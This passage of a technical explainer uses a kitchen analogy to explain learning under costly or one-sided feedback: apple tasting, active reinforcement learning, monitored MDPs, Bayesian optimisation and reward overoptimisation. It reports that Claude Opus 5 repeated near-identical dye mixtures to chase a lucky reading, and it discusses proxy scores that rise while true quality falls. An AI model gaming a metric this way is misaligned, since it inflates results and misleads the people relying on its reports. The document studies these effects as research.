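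The staff can learn more from the same number of tastings by concentrating on pies whose scores are hard to predict. Mozer recommends a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, which divides the tests among groups in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 points for the 80 pies with high predicted scores and 1.2 points for the 20 with low predicted scores. Neyman's rule divides ten tastings into about six and four, where proportional sampling would give eight and two. This reduces the variance of the estimate by about a quarter. Because the sample isn't proportional, the staff have to weight the results by group size.

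Pies with low predicted scores are also the ones guests are least likely to miss. But if the staff tasted only those, they would never discover bad pies with high predicted scores.

Drift can take several forms, which call for different responses.

| What the staff see | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The average error moves away from its usual value | A new supplier, camera or model version | Recalculate the correction from tastings since the change |
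| The average error is steady, but individual errors get larger | The proxy no longer tracks the differences between pies | Give the predictions less weight and taste more |
| Errors get larger for one recipe or one range of predictions | The model had few similar examples in training | Correct that group separately |
| Predicted scores rise while tasting scores stay flat or fall | The system is raising the proxy without improving the food | Judge that policy by tastings alone until the cause is clear |

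The staff can also get some warning without using up any food by comparing each day's photographs and instrument readings with those from pies that tasters have already eaten. A crust darker than any in the records is like a beer with more ethyl acetate than any in the training data. The model will still score the pie, but no tasting supports that score, so the staff should taste a few such pies in addition to the random sample.

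## Learning when only consumed outputs give feedback

The staff can't correct a proxy, and the system can't learn anything about cooking, until somebody eats the food. What is lost in getting each result depends on who eats it.

When cooks learn about their food from the guests who eat it, a good portion isn't wasted, because they would have sold it anyway. Only a bad portion does harm. But the cooks learn nothing about dishes they decide not to serve.

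A kitchen that uses a taster can have any dish tasted, but it pays for the taster's time whatever the result, so it has to decide when another result is no longer worth the price. Theorists call learning from paid results "active reinforcement learning". Learning from guests is the apple-tasting problem mentioned earlier.

### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) describes a learner that receives apples one at a time and either eats each one or throws it away. Eating a bad apple and throwing away a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only if it eats it.

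This one-sided feedback differs from the feedback in a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of its pick. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) explains that in apple tasting, accepting an apple reveals how both choices would have turned out. If the apple was bad, for example, rejecting it would have been right. Rejecting an apple reveals nothing about either choice.

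A learner that rejects too early may therefore never find its error. Suppose a program decides which of the kitchen system's new recipes to serve, and it accepts anchovy recipes as long as at least half of those served so far were good. 70% of anchovy recipes are good. If the first one served is bad, which has a 30% chance, the program rejects all the others, and its record for anchovies stays at zero good out of one. Over a long run of recipes, the chance that it stops serving anchovy recipes at some point is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%.

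The opposite error corrects itself. If the program overrates squid, guests leave their squid uneaten until its record falls below half.

*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) analyses this weakness in greedy learners, which always act on the best fit to the labels they have. A bank that lends only to people its model approves never learns whether the others would have repaid. To avoid this, a learner sometimes has to accept cases it expects to be bad, such as loan applicants the bank's model would reject.

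### Trying food that the system would reject

One lender lent to some applicants it would normally have turned down. The data in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) cover 59,593 loan applications, of which the lender accepted 39,579 and rejected 18,047. It granted the remaining loans without scoring the borrowers, so they represent everyone who applied. Their default rate was 1.7 times that of the accepted borrowers.

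If 10% of accepted borrowers default, that ratio implies a default rate of about 32% among the rejected applicants. The lender would be right to consider them riskier, but about two in three would have repaid, which it could not have learned from the loans it normally makes.

Long and colleagues found a general way to build such trials into a learner. They start with a learner designed to see every label. The new learner eats every apple the original would eat. When the original would reject an apple, the new learner eats it anyway with a small probability p.

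Suppose that over T apples the original learner eats at most M₊ bad ones and rejects at most M₋ good ones. The new learner eats up to pT more bad apples as experiments. It also misses an average of about 1/p good apples before an experiment reveals each wrong rejection. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most about

M₊ + pT + M₋/p.

The best p is √(M₋/T), which gives M₊ + 2√(T × M₋). The kitchen system writes 900 recipes in six months. If the original learner would wrongly reject at most one good recipe, for example, the kitchen should serve one in 30 of the recipes it would otherwise reject. It can expect up to 30 bad dishes from these experiments and about 30 missed good ones, in addition to M₊.

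The staff should choose the experiments at random and record the probability they used. If they serve one in 30 rejected recipes, each result counts as 30 when they estimate how many good recipes they are missing. If they try 59 rejected recipes and all are bad, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rejected recipes are good, using the same arithmetic as a zero-failure plan.

The staff should leave out recipes that the system rejected for safety reasons, because those need a laboratory test. If a dish is only likely to disappoint, they could pay a taster to try it instead of serving it to a guest.

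### How many mistakes the best learner makes

Some problems need far more of these experiments than others. In *Apple Tasting* (2023), Raman, Subedi and colleagues calculated how many mistakes the best possible learner makes when an adversary chooses the apples and their order. The learner has a list of possible rules for telling good apples from bad, one of which classifies every apple correctly.

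Over T apples, the number of mistakes must either stay below a fixed limit, grow in proportion to √T, or grow in proportion to T. The √T rate never occurs when the learner sees every label.

Suppose the kitchen buys fish from many suppliers and knows that exactly one of them sells bad fish. It can buy from everyone until it gets a bad fish, then avoid that supplier, so it makes at most one mistake. Now suppose exactly one supplier sells good fish. If the kitchen learned whether every fish was good, including the ones it rejected, it could reject everything until the good supplier turned up, again making only one mistake. But under one-sided feedback, it would never find the good supplier that way, so it has to try suppliers that are probably bad, and its mistakes can grow as √T.

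Raman and colleagues measure this difference with a number they call the effective width. A learner that sees every label may have to risk rejecting a few good apples to keep the number of bad ones it eats below a fixed limit, however many apples arrive. The effective width is the smallest number of wrong rejections it must allow, plus one.

- If the width is 1, the learner can eat every apple that any remaining rule calls good. It never rejects a good apple, and each bad one rules out at least one possibility. Its mistakes stay below a fixed limit.
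- If the width W is larger but finite, the mistakes grow roughly as √((W − 1) × T). The kitchen looking for its one good supplier has a width of 2.
- If the width is infinite, the adversary can force mistakes on a fixed share of all the apples.

Real guests don't follow any rule perfectly, so the usual goal is low regret, which here means few mistakes beyond those of the best single rule. Raman and colleagues show that with noisy labels, regret grows roughly as √T for any list of rules that a learner could master if it saw every label.

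The method gives each rule a weight and usually follows the weighted vote, but always keeps a minimum chance of serving a dish. With ten rules and 1,000 dishes, that minimum is 3.4%, even for a dish that every rule rejects. When such a dish is served, the method counts the result about 30 times to make up for similar dishes it didn't serve. On average, it makes at most 144 more mistakes than the best rule. This bound is weak for 1,000 dishes, but it holds for any sequence of dishes and labels fixed in advance, even by an adversary.

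### Choosing which apple to eat next

In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner see all n apples first and choose their order, as a shopper at a market can, instead of taking them in an order set by an adversary. They compare this with a company choosing whom to interview next from a pile of job applications. The kitchen has the same freedom when it decides which of the system's new recipes to cook first.

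The order in which dishes are considered can greatly affect how many mistakes a learner makes. Suppose guests like every dish up to some unknown level of chilli and dislike everything hotter. An adversary can keep sending dishes whose heat lies between the hottest known good dish and the mildest known bad one, so the learner has to guess every time. A learner that chooses the order can serve the mildest dish first and work upwards. Its only mistake is the first dish that is too hot, because the learner can then reject all the rest.

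Devale and colleagues use three numbers to sort lists of rules by difficulty:

- The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of apples for which every combination of good and bad fits some rule. Within such a set, knowing some of the labels is no help in predicting the others.
- The star number is the size of the largest set of apples that might all be bad, or might all be bad except for any one of them. It measures how long a learner could search for a single good apple.
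- The self-directed dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on a learner that chooses the order and sees every label, including those of the apples it rejects.

If one of the rules is always right, there are four possible rates.

| Property of the list of rules | Mistakes over n apples, in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Infinite VC dimension | Proportional to n |
| Finite VC dimension, infinite star number | About √n, ignoring logarithms |
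| Finite star number, infinite self-directed dimension | Growing without limit, but no faster than log n |
| Finite star number and self-directed dimension | Below a fixed limit |

The √n rate comes from a problem like the kitchen's. Suppose there are ten recipes with ten portions each. There is a 35% chance that all ten recipes are bad. Otherwise exactly one is good, and each recipe is equally likely to be the good one. Every bad portion served and every good portion thrown away counts as a mistake.

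If the kitchen throws everything away, it loses ten good portions 65% of the time, an average of 6.5 mistakes. If it serves one portion of each recipe until it finds the good one, it also averages 6.5. Giving up after five bad recipes averages 7.3. Devale and colleagues prove that no strategy averages fewer than 6.5. With 100 recipes of 100 portions each, and the odds adjusted to match, the minimum average is about 66.

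For lists with a finite VC dimension, their main method repeats two steps. It first discards any rule that calls very few of the remaining apples good. This is safe because, if such a rule is right, the learner has few good apples left to lose. It then eats the apple that the most surviving rules call good. If that apple is bad, all those rules are wrong, so each bad apple eliminates many rules at once.

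A random sample works just as well when the labels are fixed in advance, as they normally are for food. The learner eats about √(V × n) apples chosen at random, where V is the VC dimension and n is the number of apples, and uses the results to predict the rest. With 900 apples and a V of 1, it eats 30 and makes at most 61 mistakes in total on average.

Choosing the order helps much less when no rule is always right. Regret then grows roughly as √(V × n), the same rate as for a learner that chooses its order and sees every label.

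### Paying for each result

In all these models, eating a good apple carries no penalty. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives an example in which every result costs money. Two cheap treatments are on trial, and doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each patient. After 200 patients, the two treatments have almost the same average results. At some point another evaluation isn't worth £5,000, but standard bandit methods don't account for that price.

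Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, add the price to the problem. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to pay a query cost c to see the reward. The reward counts towards the agent's total even if the agent doesn't see it. If the agent chooses among several options n times, its expected regret is

E[ Σ (μ* − Rₜ + c × Qₜ) ],

where μ* is the average reward of the best option, Rₜ is the reward at step t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent paid to see that reward and 0 if it didn't.

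Regret grows at a different rate when getting feedback adds its own loss. Suppose the average scores of two curries differ by Δ. The kitchen needs roughly 1/Δ² results to tell which is better. If seeing results adds no loss, the kitchen loses only Δ each time it serves the worse curry, so it loses about Δ × 1/Δ², or 1/Δ, while learning. If it never learns, it may lose nΔ. Regret is largest, at about √n, when these two losses are equal, which happens when Δ is about 1/√n.

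When each result costs c, learning costs about c/Δ² even if the curries are almost the same. That cost equals nΔ when Δ is (c/n)^(1/3), which makes regret about c^(1/3) × n^(2/3). If c is 1 and the kitchen serves a million portions, the worst-case regret is on the order of 10,000, compared with 1,000 when results are free. Most of the difference comes from the cost of distinguishing curries that are nearly equally good.

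In this model, the best plan is to collect results for a while and then stop for good. If a result isn't worth collecting today, it won't be worth collecting tomorrow, because the agent will know no more than it does now and will have fewer portions left on which to use the information. This assumes that the options never change. A kitchen whose suppliers and models change can't stop permanently, because an old result may no longer apply.

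The model also assumes that the cost of seeing a reward is constant and that the agent must decide immediately whether to see it. The kitchen could put off deciding whether to taste each curry by freezing a portion of it.

### When to stop paying

Ordinary exploration methods don't determine when to observe a result, and Schulze and Evans explain why several of them may never observe any. Optimistic methods plan as if uncertain options were known to be good. Thompson sampling draws one plausible version of the world at random and plans as if it were true. In both cases the agent acts as if it already knew the rewards, so it has no reason to observe them when each observation subtracts c from its total reward. A method that learns the value of each action by trial and error also goes wrong, because taking an action and observing its reward is always worth c less than taking the same action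 without observing it.

A more sensible method is to estimate how much the next result would improve the agent's choice, and test again if the improvement is worth more than c. This greedy rule tends to stop too soon. Suppose seven of ten tasted portions of curry A were good and five of ten portions of curry B. One more good portion would raise B only to six out of eleven, and one more bad portion would lower A only to seven out of eleven. The kitchen would still serve A in either case, so the greedy rule gives the next tasting a value of zero. But seven good portions of B in a row would put it ahead, and that could be worth discovering if the kitchen has thousands of portions still to serve.

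Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that looks further ahead, the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent pays for a result only if

c × m < α × L.

Here m is a rough estimate of how many results in a row the second-best option would need to catch up with the best. L is the expected loss if the agent commits to its current favourite for all remaining steps, and α sets how willing the agent is to seek feedback.

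For the two curries, their formula gives an m of 7 if the kitchen started with no opinion about either. If getting each result means giving up the value of two good portions, the left side is 14. Committing to A loses an average of about 0.021 good portions per portion served, because B may be better. With α set to 1, the kitchen should therefore keep collecting results if it has more than about 665 portions still to serve.

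Krueger and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated problem with six options. One succeeded 70% of the time, one 50% and the other four 40%. The agent made 10,000 choices. Each success was worth 1, and seeing the result of a choice cost 2. Paying every time would have cost 20,000, far more than the roughly 7,000 that always choosing the best option would earn. Choosing at random and never paying would have earned about 2,300 less than always choosing the best option, on average.

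They compared their rule with a standard bandit method that stopped buying results after a fixed number of steps. The new rule had slightly lower average regret, and its performance depended much less on the choice of α than the other method's did on the stopping time. This is useful because the best stopping time depends on success rates the agent doesn't know in advance. In other tests, with costs of 2 and 50, the rule never quite beat the best alternative but performed more consistently across the two costs.

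Schulze and Evans tried planning further ahead by simulating many possible futures, including some in which the agent gives up reward to see results. An existing method of this kind requested far too few results. Its simulated agents didn't use the results they saw, so requesting them seemed to have no benefit, and the real agent then had little information to improve the simulations. Schulze and Evans let the simulated agents learn during each simulation. The new version was close to optimal on small problems and outperformed simpler rules on larger ones, but it needed more computation.

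### Steps that no choice can avoid

An agent that takes several steps in a row also has to decide which steps to ask about. A chess player, for example, gains nothing by asking how good the starting position is, because every game starts there and the answer couldn't change any of the player's moves.

If every dinner starts with the same bread and soup and the system chooses only the dessert, it should request feedback only on desserts. Schulze and Evans call this situation Late Fork. In what they call Early Fork, the system chooses at the start of the evening between two complete menus with no courses in common. Every course then affects which menu is better, so any of them may be worth tasting.

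Krueger and colleagues tested this in a simulated environment shaped like a long Y, where the agent has no real choice until the end. Methods that estimated the value of each result separately did better there, because they didn't request results from the stretch before the choice. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, the same methods requested too many results. When the penalty for requesting a result was high, never requesting any worked remarkably well.

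A system that minimises its own losses tests an output only when it can use the result itself. If it has to serve the soup however it tastes, it has no reason to have anyone taste it. The supervisor may still want the soup tasted, because they can change the menu. People who want to check steps like this have to set aside separate tests for them.

### Results that nobody can see

A kitchen may have no affordable way to find out what happened to the food it delivered, whereas active reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can observe any result by accepting a penalty. Reinforcement learning normally describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, in which the agent's actions change the state of its surroundings and earn rewards. A monitored Markov decision process adds a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees each reward.

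The monitor could be a supervisor, a sensor or a laboratory. It has its own states, such as on and off, which the agent may be able to change. In one example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent has to go out of its way to push a button before it can see the rewards it needs. The agent is assumed to see either the true reward or nothing. Hidden rewards still count, so the agent's task stays the same if a supervisor goes home.

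*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies what an agent should do if some rewards always stay hidden, so that it can never learn from experience whether they are high or low. In the proposed approach, the agent assumes that every reward it has never seen has the lowest possible value and chooses the best policy under that assumption.

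But an agent that assumes the worst too early may avoid rewards that are merely hard to see. The method therefore alternates between episodes in which the agent tries to see rewards it has never seen and episodes in which it follows the cautious policy. After N failed attempts to see a reward, the method uses the formula for a zero-failure plan to calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next attempt will succeed. As the failures mount, the agent gradually gives that reward less priority and spends a shrinking share of its episodes on such searches.

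Kazemipour and colleagues compared this method with the best earlier one on 48 small simulated problems, and it did better on 43 and about as well on the other five. In one problem, the agent could turn on a monitor for a small penalty at each step, but the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time. The new method still found the best cautious policy, while the earlier one kept visiting squares whose rewards it could never see. When the agent knew in advance how the monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps.

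In that problem, the hidden rewards were as bad as possible, so caution was certain to help. Kazemipour and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, in which a cautious agent chooses between a snake, some gold bars and a path whose result it can never see. It takes the gold, even if the hidden path leads to a more valuable treasure chest. Similarly, a kitchen system that assumes the worst about delivered food would stop delivering, however much customers liked it. Its behaviour also depends on what its designers enter as the lowest possible reward. The system may accept the risk of delivering if they enter the value of a bland meal, but almost certainly won't if they enter the value of a poisoning.

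### Guessing the hidden results

A less cautious system could predict hidden rewards from similar ones it has seen. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot earned 1 point for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one and lost 0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

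In the first test, the robot could give up 0.2 points at any step to see its reward. A version that learned to predict rewards soon stopped doing this and kept watering well. A version that treated hidden rewards as zero kept giving up points at every step. Another version, which ignored every step with a hidden reward, learned to give up points whenever it watered a plant.

The researchers then made rewards visible only in the left half of the room. The robot had no feedback on whether plants on the right needed water, but it treated them like those on the left and watered both about equally well. When the researchers put cacti in the right half, the robot watered those too, at a similar rate. Each watering lost the robot a point, but it kept watering them because it never saw the penalties.

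To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 models to predict rewards. The models tended to disagree about unfamiliar plants. The robot repeatedly drew ten of the models and adjusted its policy to do well according to the most pessimistic one or, in a second version, the most pessimistic five. Both versions watered some unfamiliar plants up to five times less often, while watering familiar ones at least as often as before.

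Most of that reduction came from one kind of unfamiliar plant. The original robot watered that kind about four times per episode on average (95% interval 0.8 to 8) and hardly ever watered the others. Caution also helps only if water is likely to harm unfamiliar plants. If they needed water, the careful robot would let more of them die.

A kitchen that learns only from guests in its dining room could make the same mistake with deliveries. Its predictions may be accurate for stew, which travels well, but not for chips, which go soft in the box. Making the system cautious about unfamiliar dishes might not prevent this error, because a familiar dish can change on the way. The staff can find out by ordering a few deliveries to their own homes and eating them.

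## Searching for a better recipe with few trials

The learners described so far choose among existing recipes. A kitchen can also search for better ones, but it can cook only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Ten ingredients at five levels each give nearly ten million recipes. Staff have to cook a recipe and people have to eat it in every trial, so the kitchen must choose its trials carefully.

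Bayesian optimisation chooses each trial with a statistical model of how the score depends on the recipe. The staff fit the model to the trials so far, use it to pick the most promising untried recipe, cook and taste that recipe, and refit the model. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the method as suited to problems with no more than about 20 adjustable quantities and a budget of at most a few hundred trials.

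### Two rounds of shortbread

Suppose the kitchen varies only the sugar in its shortbread, from 100 to 300 grams in steps of 25, and enough people taste each version to make its average score exact. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which is based on the assumption that similar versions score similarly and gives each untried version an expected score and a standard deviation. Before any trials, every version in this example has an expected score of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The assumed correlation between scores is 0.6 for versions 50 grams apart, 0.13 at 100 grams and almost zero at 200.

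The staff first test the two extremes. The 100-gram version scores 4 and the 300-gram version scores 6. For 250 grams, the 300-gram trial raises the expected score to 5 + 0.6 × (6 − 5) = 5.6 and cuts the standard deviation to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. The 100-gram trial, being further away, lowers the expected score by only 0.01, to 5.59.

To choose the next version, the staff calculate each candidate's expected improvement. This is the average amount by which it would beat the best score so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. If a candidate has expected score μ and standard deviation σ, and the best score so far is f*, then

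EI = (μ − f*) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ.

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area to the left of z. (The formula printed in Frazier's tutorial agrees with this only when μ is no higher than f*.) For 250 grams, z is −0.51, and the expected improvement is −0.41 × 0.304 + 0.8 × 0.350, which is about 0.155 points.

| Sugar | Round 1: expected score | Round 1: expected improvement | Round 2: expected score | Round 2: expected improvement |
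|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 g | 4.4 ± 0.8 | 0.007 | 4.6 ± 0.8 | 0.002 |
| 200 g | 5.0 ± 1.0 | 0.079 | 5.7 ± 0.7 | 0.058 |
| 225 g | 5.3 ± 0.9 | 0.121 | 6.3 ± 0.4 | 0.064 |
| 250 g | 5.6 ± 0.8 | 0.155 | 6.5 (tasted) | 0 |
| 275 g | 5.9 ± 0.5 | 0.135 | 6.4 ± 0.2 | 0.026 |

The staff bake the 250-gram version, and it scores 6.5. In the second round, 275 grams has the highest expected score of the untried versions, but its score is almost certain to be close to those of its neighbours. The 225-gram version's score is less certain, so it has a better chance of being much higher. The staff bake that version, and it scores 6.3. After that, no untried version has an expected improvement above 0.004 points, so they can stop and serve the 250-gram version.

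The result depends on the assumed correlations. If shortbread turned bitter abruptly above some amount of sugar, the model would underestimate the uncertainty about versions near the ones already tasted. Optimisers usually estimate the correlations from the trials themselves, but two or three trials are too few for that.

### Noisy scores, batches and cheap trials

Real panels don't give exact scores. Expected improvement was designed for trials without noise, as *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) notes, and repeating such a trial is pointless. With noise, the best score so far may be partly luck. If the model predicted 5 for the 300-gram version and the panel's average is 6, with a standard error of 0.45 points, the new estimate should be about 5.8. Frazier recommends comparing candidates with the highest estimate among the recipes already tried, instead of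 the highest score. The calculation also has to include how a new trial would change the estimates for old recipes, so the best next trial may be a repeat.

If a kitchen cooks five recipes a day, staff have to choose all five before they see any scores. They shouldn't simply take the five with the highest expected improvement, because those may be nearly the same recipe. One shortcut Frazier describes is to pretend that the first choice has already received the score the model predicts, then choose the next. In round 1 of the shortbread search, this lowers the expected improvement of 275 grams from 0.135 to 0.026, and 200 grams becomes the best second choice after 250. Baking in batches saves time but can waste a trial, since staff who waited for the 250-gram result would have baked 225 grams next instead of 200.

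Cheap trials can narrow the field before expensive ones. Suppose a full trial of a pasta dish measures its quality exactly and uses $100 of food, while tasting only the sauce uses $5. With $500, the staff could give five random recipes a full trial, or taste 40 sauces and give full trials to the three recipes with the best sauces. If sauce scores have a correlation of 0.6 with dish quality, the best dish from the second plan will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average recipe, compared with 1.2 for the first plan. If the correlation is only 0.2, the two plans do about equally well.

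Expected improvement can't be used to value such trials, because tasting a sauce never produces a better finished dish. Frazier suggests the knowledge gradient, which measures how much a trial is expected to raise the highest estimate among all recipes, tried or untried. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) extends Bayesian optimisation to experiments with several stages, so that measurements from one stage can guide later ones. Similarly, a cook might taste the sauce before deciding whether to add the lobster.

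### Google's cookies

In *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (2017), Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues describe 144 trials of chocolate chip cookies, 90 at Google's Pittsburgh office and 54 at its headquarters in Mountain View, California. An optimiser called Vizier proposed the recipes using expected improvement. It first varied the salt, vanilla, total sugar, share of brown sugar, and amount and type of chocolate. The researchers later let it vary the butter, egg and baking soda too, and added orange extract and cayenne pepper.

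The Pittsburgh team usually baked 12 recipes at a time, with about 20 cookies of each. They ran out of some kinds on the first day and cut the cookies in half from then on. About 31 colleagues returned forms at each tasting, and each rated about ten recipes against a control cookie. Each recipe therefore received roughly 26 ratings from about 20 cookies.

In Mountain View, the cookies were one of the desserts at lunch. Testing a recipe took about 1,000 cookies but typically produced only 56 ratings, because few people stopped at the tablet by the exit. Most of those cookies weren't a testing expense, since diners would have eaten some dessert anyway. But there was no control cookie, and the food service insisted that its chefs could veto or edit recipes. When a chef changed one, the researchers replaced Vizier's version in the database with the chef's, so that each score matched the recipe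 people had eaten.

Vizier carried results from one study to the next by keeping the model of the earlier trials and fitting a new one to the differences between the earlier model's predictions and the new scores. This works even if the new tasters use a different scale, as long as they prefer roughly the same recipes. The Californians wanted less sugar and less cayenne, so the Pittsburgh results may have helped less than the researchers had hoped. The difference in preferred recipes may not have been entirely due to taste, because the California bakeries also chilled the dough overnight and served the cookies about two hours after baking, which was a change in the process.

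The best-rated California cookie averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale, between "very good" and "excellent". For each city, Kochanski and colleagues published both the best-rated recipe and the one their model predicted would score highest. In Pittsburgh, the best-rated recipe had 108 grams of sugar and the model's had 262, for the same amount of flour. The researchers didn't report a tasting that compared the two. Their evidence of progress also came from the model, which predicted that its top recipe in each study would score 0.9 to 2.9 standard deviations above a random recipe.

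### Laboratories run by language models

Self-driving laboratories run this kind of search with robots. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) lists examples from carbon nanotubes to battery protocols. In some recent studies, a language model now chooses the experiments.

The largest of these concerned cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In six months they tested about 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates and collected almost 150,000 data points. Each reaction used 20 microlitres of material.

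A plate has 384 wells. GPT-5 could propose 78 mixtures per plate, and the robots made each one four times, filling 312 wells. The other 72 held controls and known amounts of the protein used to calibrate the readings. Each plate tested about one new mixture for every five wells.

In early plates, the standard deviation among replicates was often more than 40% of their average. The staff changed some of the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical standard deviation fell to 17%. With four replicates, this reduced the standard error of a mixture's average from about 20% to 8.5%. Without the change, they would have needed about 22 wells per mixture to reach the same standard error. A kitchen may likewise gain more from weighing its ingredients properly than from extra tastings.

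The researchers retested the most promising mixtures in larger plates and in tubes, where reactions get more oxygen. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram in tubes, 40% less than the previous record of $698, with a 27% higher yield. All six finalists cost between $422 and $470 a gram, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky measurement. But the mixture that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield of the six in the small plates, so the researchers would have missed it if they had kept only the best small-plate results.

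The comparison used the published figures for the old record, not a new run in the same laboratory. People also contributed to the gain by improving the DNA template and the cell extract between rounds, buying ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, and giving it the paper describing the previous record. They wrote the robots' protocols, prepared and loaded the materials, and ran the tube tests by hand. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) cautions that the results cover one protein and one production system.

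Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a language model with Bayesian optimisation in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue dye with water to match the light absorption of a target mixture, using a fresh well for each of 48 trials. For three targets, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 needed 10, 23 and 11 trials. Bayesian optimisation needed 21 and 34 for two of them and never matched the third.

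Each method had only one run per target. The Bayesian optimiser also spent its first 12 trials on random mixtures, while Claude began with a survey of five, which probably explains part of Claude's lead. Claude could have used Bayesian optimisation software but fitted simple curves to the data instead.

### Overrated winners

Once Claude had decided that only measurement noise separated its mixtures from the target, it kept making nearly identical mixtures to get a lucky reading. This didn't affect the trial counts above, since it had already matched the targets, but it could inflate the best final score. A kitchen system could do the same by cooking one stew ten times with trivial changes. If each panel's average has a standard error of 0.45 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 0.7 points too high on average. The staff can prevent this by averaging the scores of near-identical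 recipes.

Honest searches have the same problem, because the recipe with the highest score is the most likely to have been lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from the decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler, in which three options are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper confirms that this overestimate shrinks as the true differences between the options grow.

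Suppose the staff compare 25 new recipes, with ten tastings each. If portions and tasters both vary by a standard deviation of 1 point, as in the earlier stew example, each recipe's average has a standard error of 0.45 points. If the recipes' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the winner will score about 1.3 points above the average recipe, but its true quality will be only about 0.7 points above average.

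Ten new tastings of the winner would give an unbiased estimate of its quality. With 50 tastings to spare, the staff could repeat the top five recipes ten times each and choose again using all the scores. This would raise the true quality of their final choice more than twice as much as spreading the 50 tastings over all 25 recipes. The combined scores would still slightly overstate the new winner's quality, so any claim about its quality should rest on tastings the staff did not use to choose it.

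In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, reused throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 questions set aside. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

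Testing the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. The resulting estimates didn't overstate the gain on average, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't lead to better final instructions than keeping whichever version scored higher.

A kitchen deciding whether to replace its current stew needs to know how much better the new recipe is than the old one. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes this from how good the winner is in itself. The staff should therefore serve both stews at the final tasting, so that a generous panel or a cold evening affects both scores equally.

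## Training a model on few true labels and many predicted ones

Unlike searching for a better recipe, training changes the system that writes the recipes, making its later recipes resemble the ones that scored well. This takes far more scores than tasters can give, so a proxy has to supply most of them. Picking recipes that the proxy overrates is a bigger problem in training than in search, because each update makes the system produce more recipes like them.

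### When the proxy's score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their proxies were reward models, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two outputs people prefer. Because human comparisons are expensive, the researchers used one large reward model in place of people. They treated its labels as true, trained smaller reward models on them, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models.

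They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising but the true score peaked and then fell, which they called overoptimisation.

To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new policy's outputs differ from the old one's. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true score followed

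R = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

If a kitchen's proxy had an α of 1 and a β of 0.25, the true score would peak at a d of 2, which corresponds to picking the recipe with the highest proxy score out of about 150. That recipe would be 1 standard deviation better than average. Picking from 10,000 recipes the same way would give one only 0.81 standard deviations better than average.

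The ordinary noise behind the winner's curse doesn't cause such a fall. If the noise is independent of quality and normally distributed, quality keeps improving, but more slowly than the proxy score. A fall means the errors follow some other pattern, as when a photo model overrates pies brushed with caramel colouring.

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy diverges from the original one. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early, in that the policy moved less far but its true score at any given divergence was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

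With fewer than about 2,000 labeled comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Each comparison of two dishes uses up two portions, so a kitchen that tastes 25 portions a day would need 160 days to make 2,000 comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy should move for a given number of labels. In their model, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

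σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

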